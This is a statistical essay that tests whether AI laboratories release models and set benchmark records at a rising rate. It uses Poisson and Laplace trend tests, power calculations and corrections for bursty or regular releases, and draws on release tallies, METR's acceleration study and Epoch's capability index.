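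### How many releases a test needs

A test that finds no rise is only informative if it had a good chance of finding one. That chance is its power. Suppose a laboratory doubles its release rate between two periods of equal length. Each release then falls in the later period with probability 2/3 rather than 1/2. For a one-sided 5% test with 80% power, the normal approximation to the binomial gives the necessary total:

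$$n = \left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12} + 0.842\sqrt{\tfrac23\cdot\tfrac13}}{\tfrac23 - \tfrac12}\right)^2 \approx 54.$$

That means about 18 releases before the doubling and 36 after it. The exact binomial calculation gives a slightly higher total, 58, because counts are whole numbers and the test's false-positive rate is therefore usually below the 5% allowed. Detecting a smaller change takes far more data: a 50% rise takes about 153 releases, whereas a quadrupling takes about 15 (own calculations).

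No laboratory has close to 54 releases. SwiftAlerts counts between 5 and 13 major releases for each of five companies from early 2023 to June 2026. If a company's release rate had doubled halfway through that period, the test would usually have failed to detect it (own calculations).

| Laboratory | Releases | Needed in the later half for significance | Chance of detecting a doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
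| Anthropic | 13 | 10 | 32% |
| OpenAI | 11 | 9 | 23% |
| Google | 8 | 7 | 20% |
| Meta | 7 | 7 | 6% |
| DeepSeek | 5 | 5 | 13% |

SwiftAlerts concludes from its chart that two of the five laboratories are accelerating and three are not. These numbers give little support to the claim that the other three are not accelerating. The line for Google or DeepSeek would often look flat even if the laboratory's release rate had doubled. For Anthropic and OpenAI, a real doubling would produce a significant result only a quarter to a third of the time, so a reader can't expect one from each laboratory separately.

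Waiting for more data solves the problem slowly. A laboratory that releases one model a month and then doubles its rate would take eighteen months at each rate to reach 54 releases.

Combining laboratories helps more. Lindqvist describes tests that let each series have its own rate but look for a trend they share. Each laboratory's releases count as early or late relative to that laboratory's own window, so a company joining in 2024 doesn't by itself produce a rise. SwiftAlerts's five laboratories have a total of 44 releases, which is short of 54 but close enough to give such a test a reasonable chance of detecting a trend. The test would assume that the laboratories release models independently, which is doubtful for companies that watch each other's launches.

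### How a constant rate can fail the test

All the p-values so far rely on the Poisson assumption that events are independent. When events come in bursts, counts vary more than they would in a Poisson process. Statisticians call this overdispersion, and it makes the tests reject a constant rate too often.

As an extreme case, suppose every launch in Segreto's tally had consisted of a main model and a smaller version, and he had counted both. He would have 48 releases in 2025 and 46 in 2026. The rate ratio would be the same, but the p-value would drop from 0.035 to about 0.004 (own calculation), although the extra entries contain no new information. He avoids this by counting a same-day family once, but that rule can't correct for looser bursts, such as when one company's launch leads a rival to launch sooner.

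If the variance of the counts is twice what the Poisson distribution allows, a test with a nominal false-alarm rate of 5% has a real one of about 12%. If the variance is four times as large, the real rate is about 21% (own calculations). Reliability researchers have known about this problem for half a century. Kvaløy and Lindqvist cite a 1974 study by Lewis and Robinson, who found that the Laplace test often gave false alarms on data that could not contain a trend. They corrected for this by dividing the statistic by the coefficient of variation of the gaps between events, which is the gaps' standard deviation divided by their mean. When releases follow a regular schedule, they vary less than a Poisson process, and the uncorrected test misses real trends.

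The other common source of false alarms is choosing the period after seeing the data. If the release rate is constant and each quarter has many releases, comparing the latest quarter with the quietest of the previous four gives a significant rise about 14% of the time rather than 5% (own calculation). Starting a chart just before a burst of releases, or ending it just after one, can mislead in the same way, even if the analyst doesn't intend it.

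Fromont, Laurent and Reynaud-Bouret (2018) address a similar problem in *Adaptive tests of homogeneity for a Poisson process*. They want to detect any departure from a constant rate, including brief spikes at unknown times, so they must run many tests at once. The simplest way to keep the overall false-alarm rate at 5% is to divide 5% by the number of tests. With four candidate quarters, each comparison then needs a p-value of 1.25% or less. The paper also offers a less strict method. Under a constant rate, a known number of events is spread uniformly at random over the period, so a computer can generate thousands of constant-rate histories and repeat the whole search on each. The analyst then sets the threshold so that only 5% of those histories produce an alarm.

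The first rule would require each of the five year-on-year comparisons above to have a p-value of 1% or less. The tracker's rises in 2024 and 2025 meet that threshold, but neither of Segreto's does. His three-year trend has a Laplace statistic above 4, so it would remain significant under any reasonable correction of this kind.

### An earlier case: clusters of innovations

Economists had a similar argument about technology decades ago. In the theory of long waves, the economy rises and falls in cycles of roughly fifty years, and one version attributes these cycles to clusters of major innovations. Supporters of that version trace it to Joseph Schumpeter, although Silverberg (2003), in *Long Waves*, doubts that Schumpeter put it that way. To test the idea, researchers compiled lists of "basic" innovations, counted them by year and looked for bunching.

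The lists had the same weakness as today's tallies of flagship models. Silverberg points out that there is no obvious objective way to identify a basic innovation, that compilers mostly relied on expert opinion, and that the dates are often ambiguous. Alfred Kleinknecht merged several lists and counted each innovation once for every list that included it, which gave famous innovations extra weight.

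The statistics were also faulty. Many authors did not realise that the right null hypothesis for such counts is a Poisson process, with or without a trend. Kleinknecht and Solomou used tests designed for normally distributed data. They also split the series at dates taken from the supposed long waves. Silverberg notes that this may have picked out periods that were busy or quiet by chance.

In *Breaking the waves*, Silverberg and Verspagen (2003) proposed Poisson regression as the remedy. They built a new yearly series from the existing lists, counting each innovation once, at its earliest recorded date. Earlier work by Silverberg and Lehnert had found a highly significant exponential trend, with the rate of basic innovations growing 0.5% to 1% a year. At that pace, the rate would take 70 to 140 years to double (own calculation), compared with a little over a year for AI releases since 2023.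 Silverberg and Lehnert also found that the counts varied more than a Poisson process allows, even after accounting for the trend.

To model that extra variation, Silverberg and Verspagen turned to the negative binomial distribution, which economists also use for counts such as visits to the doctor, as IZA World of Labor's *Counting on count data models* describes. It lets the rate itself fluctuate at random around the trend, so that a count with mean $\mu$ has the variance

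$$\text{Var}(y) = \mu + \theta\mu^2,$$

where $\theta = 0$ gives back the Poisson distribution. According to Silverberg's summary, a negative binomial model with a quadratic trend fitted significantly better than a pure Poisson model with a trend of the same or higher order. The trend was therefore more complicated than steady growth, and innovations did cluster.

The innovations did not cluster in the way the theory required. Silverberg and Verspagen defined several versions of the clustering hypothesis before running any tests. They found no evidence of a regular period between clusters, or of persistence, where one busy spell makes another more likely to follow. The tests supported only the weakest version, plain overdispersion. The abstract of the working paper, *Breaking the Waves*, concludes that those who said clusters of innovations drive long waves had "stretched the statistical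 evidence too far".

De Groot and Franses (2005), in *Cycles in basic innovations*, reached a different conclusion. They fitted a Poisson regression with wave-shaped terms to yearly counts from 1764 to 1976 and reported cycles of 5, 13, 24, 34 and 61 years. Their result is hard to weigh against the earlier one because a 61-year cycle repeats only about three and a half times in 213 years, and because searching many possible cycle lengths carries the same risk as searching many starting dates.

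## Gaps between releases, laboratory by laboratory

The industry's total number of releases can rise while every company keeps its old pace, so a claim that AI is speeding up its own development has to hold within individual laboratories. On 19 June 2026, Mollick, who teaches at the Wharton business school, reasoned that if AI can improve itself even in a very limited way, laboratories with such AI should release models and products more and more often. He thought this was happening at Anthropic and OpenAI but nowhere else, not even at laboratories that had seemed to be catching up the year before.

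The claim that only two laboratories sped up is more informative than a claim about the whole industry. Most large laboratories received investment and better chips, so a speed-up at only two would suggest that those two had something the others lacked.

### SwiftAlerts' check of the claim

The next day, SwiftAlerts plotted the releases of five laboratories, counting only new flagships and major versions. It covered only models, so Mollick's claim about other products remains unchecked. For each laboratory, it plotted the number of releases in the previous four quarters, so a constant pace appears as a flat line. Anthropic's rate had roughly tripled since 2023, and OpenAI's had more than doubled. Google's was flat until a burst in the second quarter of 2026, Meta's had dropped to zero, and DeepSeek's was steady.

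A line of this kind reacts slowly because each release stays in the total for a year, so one busy quarter also raises the totals for the next three. The release counts are also small. SwiftAlerts covers 14 quarters, so at a constant rate each release has a 2/7 chance of falling in the last four. The binomial test gives these results (own calculations).

| Laboratory | Releases since early 2023 | In the last four quarters | Expected at a constant rate | One-sided p |
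|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 13 | 6 | 3.7 | 0.14 |
| OpenAI | 11 | 5 | 3.1 | 0.18 |
| Google | 8 | 4 | 2.3 | 0.17 |
| Meta | 7 | 0 | 2.0 | 1.00 |
| DeepSeek | 5 | 2 | 1.4 | 0.44 |

No single laboratory shows a statistically significant rise, which is unsurprising with so few releases. Together, Anthropic and OpenAI made 11 of their 24 releases in the last year (p = 0.054). This is moderate evidence for the first half of Mollick's claim.

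The evidence for the second half is weaker. Google's record is about as suggestive of a speed-up as OpenAI's. The other three laboratories made 6 of their 20 releases in the last year, a smaller share than the pair's. But if all five laboratories had followed the same pattern, a difference at least this large in the pair's favour would arise by chance 22% of the time (own calculation). Google's direction also depends on whose count is used, as Segreto finds that the gaps between Google's releases widened in 2026.

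For the two leaders, Segreto's mean gaps show a much clearer change.

| Mean gap in days | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, to mid-July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 116 | 55 | 29 |
| OpenAI | 103 | 52 | 35 |

Each average comes from only a few releases. A mean gap of 116 days allows about three releases in a year, and a mean gap of 29 days allows about seven by mid-July. Testing each of these short series separately ignores most of the evidence, but merging them also creates a problem.

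### What happens when schedules are merged

Suppose several laboratories each release a model exactly every 60 days, but start on unrelated days. Each schedule is perfectly regular, so the coefficient of variation of its gaps is 0. With $m$ such laboratories in one series, the squared coefficient is

$$\gamma^2 = \frac{m-1}{m+1},$$

which approaches the Poisson value of 1 as $m$ grows (own calculations).

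| Laboratories merged | Mean gap | Coefficient of variation | Chance that a gap is over twice the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 days | 0 | 0% |
| 2 | 30 days | 0.58 | 0% |
| 4 | 15 days | 0.77 | 12.5% |
| 7 | 8.6 days | 0.87 | 13.3% |
| Poisson process | any | 1 | 13.5% |

With seven laboratories, the merged series has nearly as many long gaps as a Poisson process, even though each laboratory releases every model on schedule. More generally, by the Palm–Khintchine theorem, a large number of independent series merge into something close to a Poisson process if each contributes only a small share of the events, whatever the individual series look like.

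Real releases behave in much the same way. In *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) propose that researchers who use language models register their analysis in advance and then run it on the next model released. To find out how long researchers would have to wait, they dated 20 general-purpose models that four companies released between 7 August 2025 and 27 May 2026, leaving out small and special-purpose versions. The gaps below are based on those dates (own calculations).

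| Company | Gaps in days | Mean | Coefficient of variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 98, 27, 83, 2, 50 | 52 | 0.76 |
| Anthropic | 56, 72, 13, 58, 41 | 48 | 0.47 |
| Google | 29, 64, 89 | 61 | 0.50 |
| xAI | 61, 132, 30 | 74 | 0.70 |
| All four merged | 19 gaps, from 1 to 49 | 15 | 0.97 |

Each company's releases look more regular than a Poisson process, while the merged series looks almost the same as one. Part of this difference comes from the small samples. Even in a true Poisson process, the squared coefficient of variation averages 0.83 for five gaps and 0.75 for three, rather than 1. Allowing for that, the four companies together are about 1.4 standard deviations more regular than expected by chance (own calculation), which is only weak evidence of planned schedules.

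Merging laboratories' releases is more misleading when some laboratories join partway through. Suppose two laboratories each release six models a year for two years, and three more join at the start of the second year at the same pace. The merged count rises from 12 in the first year to 30 in the second, and a test comparing the two years gives a p-value of 0.004 (own calculation). The test correctly detects a rise in the industry's total, but the result isn't evidence that any laboratory sped up, since each kept releasing six models a year.

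A stratified test avoids this by measuring each laboratory against its own window. Let $t_{ij}$ be the date of the $i$th release by laboratory $j$, counted from the start of that laboratory's window. The window lasts $\tau_j$ and contains $N_j$ releases. The test adds up the top line of the Laplace statistic over all $m$ laboratories and standardises the total:

$$Z = \frac{\displaystyle\sum_{j=1}^{m}\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{N_j} t_{ij} - \tfrac{1}{2}N_j\tau_j\Big)}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{12}\displaystyle\sum_{j=1}^{m}\tau_j^2 N_j}}.$$

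In the example, each laboratory spreads its releases evenly over its own window, so every bracket is close to zero and so is $Z$.

Segreto's mean gaps allow a rough version for Anthropic and OpenAI. They imply about 3, 7 and 7 Anthropic releases in the three periods and 4, 7 and 6 from OpenAI. The window from 1 January 2024 to 16 July 2026 lasts 928 days. With each release placed in the middle of its period, the average Anthropic release falls 136 days after the midpoint of the window and the average OpenAI release 98 days after it. This gives

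$$Z = \frac{17 \times 136 + 17 \times 98}{928\sqrt{34/12}} \approx 2.5,$$

with a one-sided p-value of 0.006. The companies' separate values are 2.1 and 1.5, so only Anthropic's is significant (own calculations). In Segreto's count, then, the two leaders did release flagship models more and more often.

The test is designed to detect a trend that the laboratories share, so opposite trends cancel out. Adding a company that slowed down, such as Meta, would lower $Z$ even if nothing changed at the other two. The test is therefore better suited to checking whether laboratories in general are speeding up than to checking Mollick's claim that some are and others aren't.

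### Correcting for regular and bursty releases

The stratified test still assumes that each laboratory's releases form a Poisson process. The Lewis–Robinson test makes the weaker assumption that they form a renewal process.

The correction works because the spread of the gaps determines how much counts fluctuate. Over a long period, the variance of the number of events in a renewal process is about $\gamma^2$ times the Poisson value, where $\gamma$ is the coefficient of variation of the gaps. The standard deviation is therefore $\gamma$ times as large, and dividing the Laplace statistic $U$ by an estimate of $\gamma$ puts it back on the normal scale:

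$$LR = \frac{U}{\hat\gamma}.$$

An imaginary laboratory releases twelve models in 24 months, and the average release date is month 15 rather than the midpoint, month 12. Its Laplace statistic is 1.5 however the releases are spaced, but whether this is evidence of a rising rate depends on how regular the releases are (own calculations).

| Release pattern | Coefficient of variation | Corrected statistic | One-sided p |
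|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 0.5 | 3.0 | 0.001 |
| Poisson | 1 | 1.5 | 0.07 |
| Bursty | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.16 |

If a laboratory releases models on a regular schedule, chance rarely shifts its releases far towards the end of the period, so even a modest shift is strong evidence of a rising rate. The same shift is weaker evidence when releases come in clumps, because one clump that happens to fall late can produce it.

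Lewis and Robinson designed their test for observation that stops at an event. Kvaløy and Lindqvist derived a version for observation that stops on a fixed date, which is the natural choice for a count of releases. One way of estimating $\gamma$ in their version makes use of the open gap. With $N$ events in a window of length $\tau$, finished gaps $X_1, \dots, X_N$ and the last event at $t_N$, it takes

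$$\tilde\mu = \frac{\tau}{N}, \qquad \tilde\sigma^2 = \frac{1}{N}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{N} X_i^2 + (\tau - t_N)^2\right) - \tilde\mu^2, \qquad \tilde\gamma = \frac{\tilde\sigma}{\tilde\mu}.$$

Their medical example shows how much the correction can matter. Researchers had timed a repeating cycle of movement in the bowel in 19 fasting people, each for one to nine complete cycles. The stratified Laplace statistic was 1.95, just short of significance at the two-sided 5% level. But the cycles were regular, with a coefficient of variation of 0.533. Dividing the statistic by this coefficient gave 3.67, with a p-value of 0.00024.

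For several laboratories, the correction multiplies each one's term under the square root by its own $\hat\gamma_j^2$. Thomas and colleagues' dates for four companies provide a trial. Each company's window runs from its first listed release to 27 May 2026, and releases at either end of the window are not counted. The uncorrected statistic is 1.18 (p = 0.12), and the corrected one is 1.79 (p = 0.04). However, estimates of $\gamma$ from three to five gaps tend to be too low, and adjusting for this raises the corrected p-value to about 0.05 (own calculations). These nine months of data from four companies therefore suggest that releases are getting faster, but the evidence is not conclusive.

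Kvaløy and Lindqvist also found in simulations that their tests give slightly too many false alarms when a series is both short and regular, as these are. They suggest shuffling the finished gaps many times, keeping the open gap at the end, and checking how often a shuffled series gives a statistic at least as extreme as the real one.

A real trend also makes the test less sensitive, because gaps that shrink over time are unequal, which raises the estimated spread $\hat\gamma$. Estimating the spread from differences between neighbouring gaps reduces this effect, but Kvaløy and Lindqvist avoided that estimator because it seemed to control false alarms less well in their simulations.

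### Meta's open gap

Leaving out the open gap since a laboratory's last release can make its release rate look too high. SwiftAlerts lists seven Meta releases from the first quarter of 2023 to Llama 4 in April 2025. The six gaps between them average a little over four months, which suggests nearly three releases a year. The list has no further Meta releases in the fourteen months to June 2026. Dividing the seven releases by the whole period, including those months, gives two a year (own calculations).

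If Meta's seven releases had fallen at random over the 14 quarters, the chance of none in the last four would be about 9% (own calculation), so the count does not justify SwiftAlerts' description of Meta as "in decline".

SwiftAlerts in June and Segreto in July both wrote that Meta had released no frontier model since Llama 4, but Axios had reported the launch of Meta's Muse Spark on 8 April 2026. By 17 July Artificial Analysis (2026) listed its successor, Muse Spark 1.1, among the leading models of the six laboratories that scored above 50 on its index. Both tallies apparently missed Muse Spark, which was released under a new name. Adding it to SwiftAlerts' count would lower the p-value for a rise across all five laboratories from 0.10 to 0.07 (own calculation), a large effect for a single entry. A long gap since a company's last listed release is therefore a good reason to check the list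 for missing models before concluding that the company has slowed down.

### Why a random day tends to fall in a long gap

Thomas and colleagues calculated that a researcher who registered a study on a random day would wait 14.5 days on average for the next model, with a median of 10.3 days. The mean gap between their releases is 15.4 days (own calculation), so the average wait would be about 7.7 days if the releases were evenly spaced.

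The expectation is wrong because long gaps contain more days. The three longest, of 43, 45 and 49 days, are only 3 of the 19 gaps but cover 137 of the 293 days. A random day therefore has a 47% chance of falling in one of them. This is length bias. The average length of the gap that contains a random day is

$$\frac{\sum X_i^2}{\sum X_i} = \mu(1+\gamma^2),$$

where $\mu$ is the mean gap and $\gamma$ is computed with the number of gaps, not that number minus one, in the denominator. Here it is $8509/293$, or 29.0 days, nearly twice the mean gap, and half of it is the 14.5-day wait (own calculation). For perfectly regular releases the wait would be half the mean gap. For a Poisson process it would equal the mean gap, so the closeness of 14.5 to 15.4 is another sign of how Poisson-like the merged series is.

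Length bias can make a constant rate look like a rising one. Suppose someone compares the seven-week gap between models in January 2026 with the average gap since then, which is 11 days (own calculation). The January figure comes from picking a date and measuring the gap around it, which favours long gaps, whereas the later average counts every gap once. A fair comparison would average all the gaps in both periods and allow for the holidays, since the seven-week gap ran from 17 December to 4 February.

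The same bias makes it a mistake to ignore the open gap. The day an analyst stops counting usually has nothing to do with the release schedule, so it too tends to fall in a long gap. Dropping the open gap therefore removes one that will probably turn out longer than average.

### Whether AI is the cause

In the month after Mollick's post, several laboratories moved closer to the leaders on one index, whereas his reasoning implies that those without self-improving AI should fall behind. Artificial Analysis reported on 17 July that SpaceXAI, Moonshot AI, Meta and Z AI had all moved to less than 10 points behind the top score since early June. Anthropic led with 60 points, followed by OpenAI with 59, Moonshot AI with 57 and SpaceXAI with 54. Six weeks is a short time and one index can mislead, but the result doesn't suggest that Anthropic and OpenAI were pulling away. Mollick also had doubts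 about Anthropic's account of its productivity, in which he saw "some marketing" as well as sincere belief, according to DeepLearning.AI's *RSI Is the New AGI*.

SwiftAlerts defends a modest version of the causal claim, that each release helps a company produce the next one. Anthropic's engineers use Claude Code to write the software that trains and tests the next Claude, and OpenAI uses Codex in the same way. SwiftAlerts also cites FlashAttention-4, a program that uses Nvidia's chips more efficiently, and the fact that OpenAI and Anthropic each hired a prominent Google researcher. These add little support, because FlashAttention is public software that other laboratories can use too, and hiring talented people is a rival explanation for faster releases.

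METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, provides better evidence about Anthropic. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI risks, spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data. Since October 2025, benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. METR attributed perhaps 80% of the speed-up to AI but called that figure uncertain, according to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*.

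The timing of the speed-up that METR found fits Segreto's gaps poorly. Anthropic's mean gap had already halved, from 116 days in 2024 to 55 in 2025, and most of 2025 came before the speed-up. If capability grew at its old pace while releases doubled, the average gain per release must have fallen by about half (own calculation). This matches Segreto's explanation that laboratories stopped saving everything for an annual flagship and began to release smaller updates between flagships. A company can make that change only once. SwiftAlerts' count omits many of these smaller updates, which may be why its evidence for a rise is weaker.

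In 2026 the gap fell again, to 29 days, and this time research may well have sped up too. But release dates can't show this, because METR's estimate relies partly on three recent models that Anthropic had not released. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that the public models alone are also consistent with a single jump with the Mythos model and an otherwise unchanged rate of progress. He thinks only the internal models rule this out. A company can therefore speed up its research without changing its release dates.

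METR also considered explanations other than AI, and was confident that faster growth in computing power for training was not responsible. According to Rodriguez's summary in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI*, METR thought that a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the speed-up but can't explain why it has lasted so long. Outsiders can check little of this argument, since Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In informal polls and interviews, staff who used the best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. The gap between that figure and 1.9 shows how poorly such impressions translate into overall progress. The study covered only Anthropic, so it does not support the causal half of Mollick's claim about OpenAI.

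Anthropic's own assessment had been more cautious. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes the threshold in the company's safety policy as having two parts: progress must be twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI must be a plausible cause. In its August risk report, Anthropic said it didn't believe its models had reached this threshold. By Mowshowitz's account, it estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times when it released Claude Opus 5.5 in September, which did not establish a doubling. A later estimate was about 1.7 times.

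METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. By early November, Anthropic was telling prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the doubling threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, thinks it already has. The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 includes values below and above two, so the benchmark scores alone aren't enough to tell which view is right.

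## New records on capability benchmarks

Benchmark records are a better guide to progress than releases, but it is harder to test whether their rate is rising. Each record raises the score the next one must beat, so a constant rate is no longer the obvious null hypothesis.

### How often chance produces a record

Suppose that laboratories never improve, and that each new model's score is an independent draw from the same distribution. Among the first $k$ models, each is equally likely to have the highest score. The $k$th model is therefore a record with probability $1/k$, and the expected number of records in $n$ attempts is

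$$E[R_n] = 1 + \frac12 + \frac13 + \dots + \frac1n \approx \ln n + 0.577.$$

That gives 5.2 records in 100 attempts and 5.9 in 200, so the second hundred adds only 0.7 of a record. If laboratories released models at a steady pace without improving them, there would be about 0.7 new records in the second year and 0.1 in the tenth (own calculations). A constant rate of records therefore implies that models are improving or that attempts are becoming more frequent.

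Yang (1975), in *On the Distribution of the Inter-Record Times in an Increasing Population*, showed that if the number of attempts grows by a factor $\lambda$ in each period, the chance that a period brings a new record settles at $1 - 1/\lambda$. He applied this to the Olympic Games and concluded that population growth could not explain how often athletes broke records. Growth in the number of releases can't explain AI records either. Releases in Keenable's tracker grew by about 62% a year, which with no improvement in quality would produce a new record in only $1 - 1/1.62$, or 38%, of years (own calculation). The index discussed below has had six or seven new records a year since 2024.

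*Records in the Presence of a Linear Trend* (Ballerini and Resnick, 1987) analyzes a model in which each attempt is better than the last by a fixed amount $c$ on average, with random variation around the trend. The share of attempts that set a record then settles at a constant above zero. If the variation follows a Gumbel distribution, a standard model for extremes, with scale $s$, that constant is $1 - e^{-c/s}$.

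This gives the null hypothesis that the test needs: with steady improvement and steady releases, records arrive at a roughly constant rate. It also shows what could raise the rate. If capability grows by $v$ points a year and laboratories release $m$ models a year, each model gains $c = v/m$ on the last, and the number of records per year is

$$r = m\left(1 - e^{-v/(ms)}\right).$$

The average jump is $v/r$. The table uses a scale of $s = 2$ points (own calculations).

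| Models a year | Records a year if $v = 14$ | Average jump | Records a year if $v = 28$ | Average jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4.1 | 3.4 points | 5.4 | 5.2 points |
| 12 | 5.3 | 2.6 points | 8.3 | 3.4 points |
| 24 | 6.1 | 2.3 points | 10.6 | 2.6 points |
| 48 | 6.5 | 2.1 points | 12.1 | 2.3 points |

Faster progress and more frequent releases both make records more frequent, so distinguishing them also requires measuring how much each record improves on the last. Faster progress makes the average improvement larger, while extra releases make it smaller.

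### The records on Epoch's index

A single benchmark is a poor source of records because models soon approach the maximum score. On ARC-AGI-1, a test of abstract puzzles, the best score has risen from 18% to 98.5%, according to Globaïa, which charts AI data. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) avoids this problem by combining many benchmarks into one score per model, with no maximum. A statistical model jointly estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each AI model's ability. Epoch AI sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of 5 points roughly corresponded to a doubling of METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete half the time.

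Epoch AI's table of 1 September 2026 lists record-setters separately for reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before answering, and for other models. Merging the lists and keeping only each day's best model leaves 18 records, starting with GPT-4. The gains and days are calculated from Epoch's scores and dates.

| Model | Release date | ECI | Gain | Days in the lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
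| GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | 126.19 | – | 352 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 29 February 2024 | 126.51 | 0.32 | 40 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 9 April 2024 | 127.61 | 1.10 | 34 |
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | 128.80 | 1.19 | 38 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20 June 2024 | 130.00 | 1.20 | 84 |
| o1-mini | 12 September 2024 | 136.64 | 6.64 | 96 |
| o1 | 17 December 2024 | 142.67 | 6.03 | 104 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31 March 2025 | 144.63 | 1.96 | 16 |
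| o3 | 16 April 2025 | 147.06 | 2.43 | 55 |
| o3-pro | 10 June 2025 | 147.51 | 0.45 | 58 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 150.00 | 2.49 | 61 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 7 October 2025 | 150.29 | 0.29 | 42 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 153.06 | 2.77 | 23 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 December 2025 | 155.07 | 2.01 | 56 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 5 February 2026 | 156.22 | 1.15 | 28 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 March 2026 | 158.55 | 2.33 | 49 |
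| GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 April 2026 | 161.71 | 3.16 | 47 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | 162.48 | 0.77 | at least 84 |

Epoch AI's newsletter *The Epoch Brief* (8 July 2026) called GPT-4's long lead a "record run". Epoch AI puts the second-longest lead, o1's, at a little over three months, far shorter than GPT-4's. After GPT-4, the lead changed 17 times, and the median finished lead lasted 48 days (own calculation).

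The lead moved to a different laboratory in only nine of those changes. In the other eight, OpenAI beat its own record, sometimes by very little. GPT-5 Pro, for example, came two months after GPT-5 and scored 0.29 points higher. How often OpenAI sets a record therefore depends partly on how it divides its progress into products.

The table includes about 225 models from GPT-4 onwards. After GPT-4, 17 of them set a new record, compared with about five if ability had never changed (own calculations). Models improved, as expected, but it is less obvious whether the records came at a rising rate.

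### Testing the record dates

There were 6 record dates in 2024, 7 in 2025 and 4 in the first eight months of 2026, a pace of 6 a year. Epoch scored 62 models in 2024, 60 in 2025 and 58 in 2026 by mid-August (own counts). Models were thus scored at a faster rate in 2026, but they did not set records more often. No model set a record in 2023 after GPT-4, and the result of a trend test depends on whether it includes that year.

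The Laplace test, described above, asks whether events fall late in the observation window. Let the window run from GPT-4's release to 1 September 2026, which is 1,267 days, and leave out GPT-4 itself because it starts the clock. The other 17 records fall on day 789 on average, and the middle of the window is day 633.5. The statistic is

$$U = \frac{13420 - 17 \times 633.5}{1267\sqrt{17/12}} \approx 1.76,$$

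where 13,420 is the sum of the record days. The one-sided p-value is 0.04, which is moderate evidence of a rising rate. If the window starts at Claude 3 Opus instead, the statistic falls to 0.11 and the p-value rises to 0.46. One gap makes the difference.

The table shows results of the same test on other reasonable lists (own calculations). The last two rows rest on the assumption that Claude Fable 5.1, released on 1 September, and GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September, set ECI records. This is plausible for Fable 5.1 because Artificial Analysis (2026) placed it four points above Fable 5 on its own index. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 65.5% on a programming benchmark, compared with 56.3% for Fable 5.1. The last row also includes Claude Fable 5.2, which set a record of 174 points in November,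 according to Globaïa's chart of Epoch's data.

| Records counted | From GPT-4: $U$ | p | From Claude 3 Opus: $U$ | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch's table, to 1 September 2026 | 1.76 | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.46 |
| The same, with same-day models counted separately | 2.34 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| The same, with only gains of at least one point | 1.44 | 0.08 | −0.42 | 0.66 |
| With the two September models, to 30 September | 2.23 | 0.01 | 0.67 | 0.25 |
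| With Claude Fable 5.2 as well, to 18 November | 2.2 | 0.01 | 0.7 | 0.26 |

The second row also counts a companion model released on the same day, such as o4-mini with o3, if it too beat the previous record. This adds five events, none in 2023, and makes the evidence look stronger even though it adds no new release dates.

The last row may be missing a record. Globaïa counts 12 changes of lead between laboratories by November, three more than Epoch's table shows up to June. If the earlier list has not changed, the lead must have passed from Anthropic to two other companies in turn and then back. This fits the Hindustan Times account that Google's Gemini 4 models had set the standard shortly before Fable 5.2 was released. Adding a Gemini record in October or early November would change the statistics to about 2.5 and 1.0 (own calculation).

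Both starting points skew the early rate. Claude 3 Opus was the first of four records in under four months, so starting there makes the early rate look high. GPT-4 is a natural place to start a history of modern AI because it was such a large advance, but starting there makes the early rate look low. A large advance makes a long wait for the next record likely, since rivals must improve more to beat it. In an earlier edition of the index, Epoch AI put GPT-4 about seven points above GPT-3.5, the previous leader. Only o1-mini and o1 made jumps of similar size, and their leads were the longest after GPT-4's.

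A gap of 352 days could also occur under a constant rate. If 17 records fell at random over the 1,267 days, the chance of at least one gap of 352 days or more would be about 7% (own calculation).

Extending the series backwards strengthens the evidence that the rate rose. GPT-3.5 led for 364 days before GPT-4 replaced it. If the window starts at GPT-3.5's release in March 2022 and GPT-4 counts as an event, the statistic for Epoch's table is 2.65, with a p-value of 0.004 (own calculation). Epoch has scored few models from 2022, so a record from that year could be missing, but two consecutive leads of about a year are stronger evidence than one.

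Records were therefore probably less frequent before 2024 than afterwards. It is much less certain whether they have become more frequent since then. From Claude 3 Opus to 1 September 2026, the record rate grew by an estimated 4% a year, with a 95% interval from roughly a halving to a doubling each year. If the rate had doubled halfway through that period, the test would have had only about a 30% chance of detecting it (own calculations).

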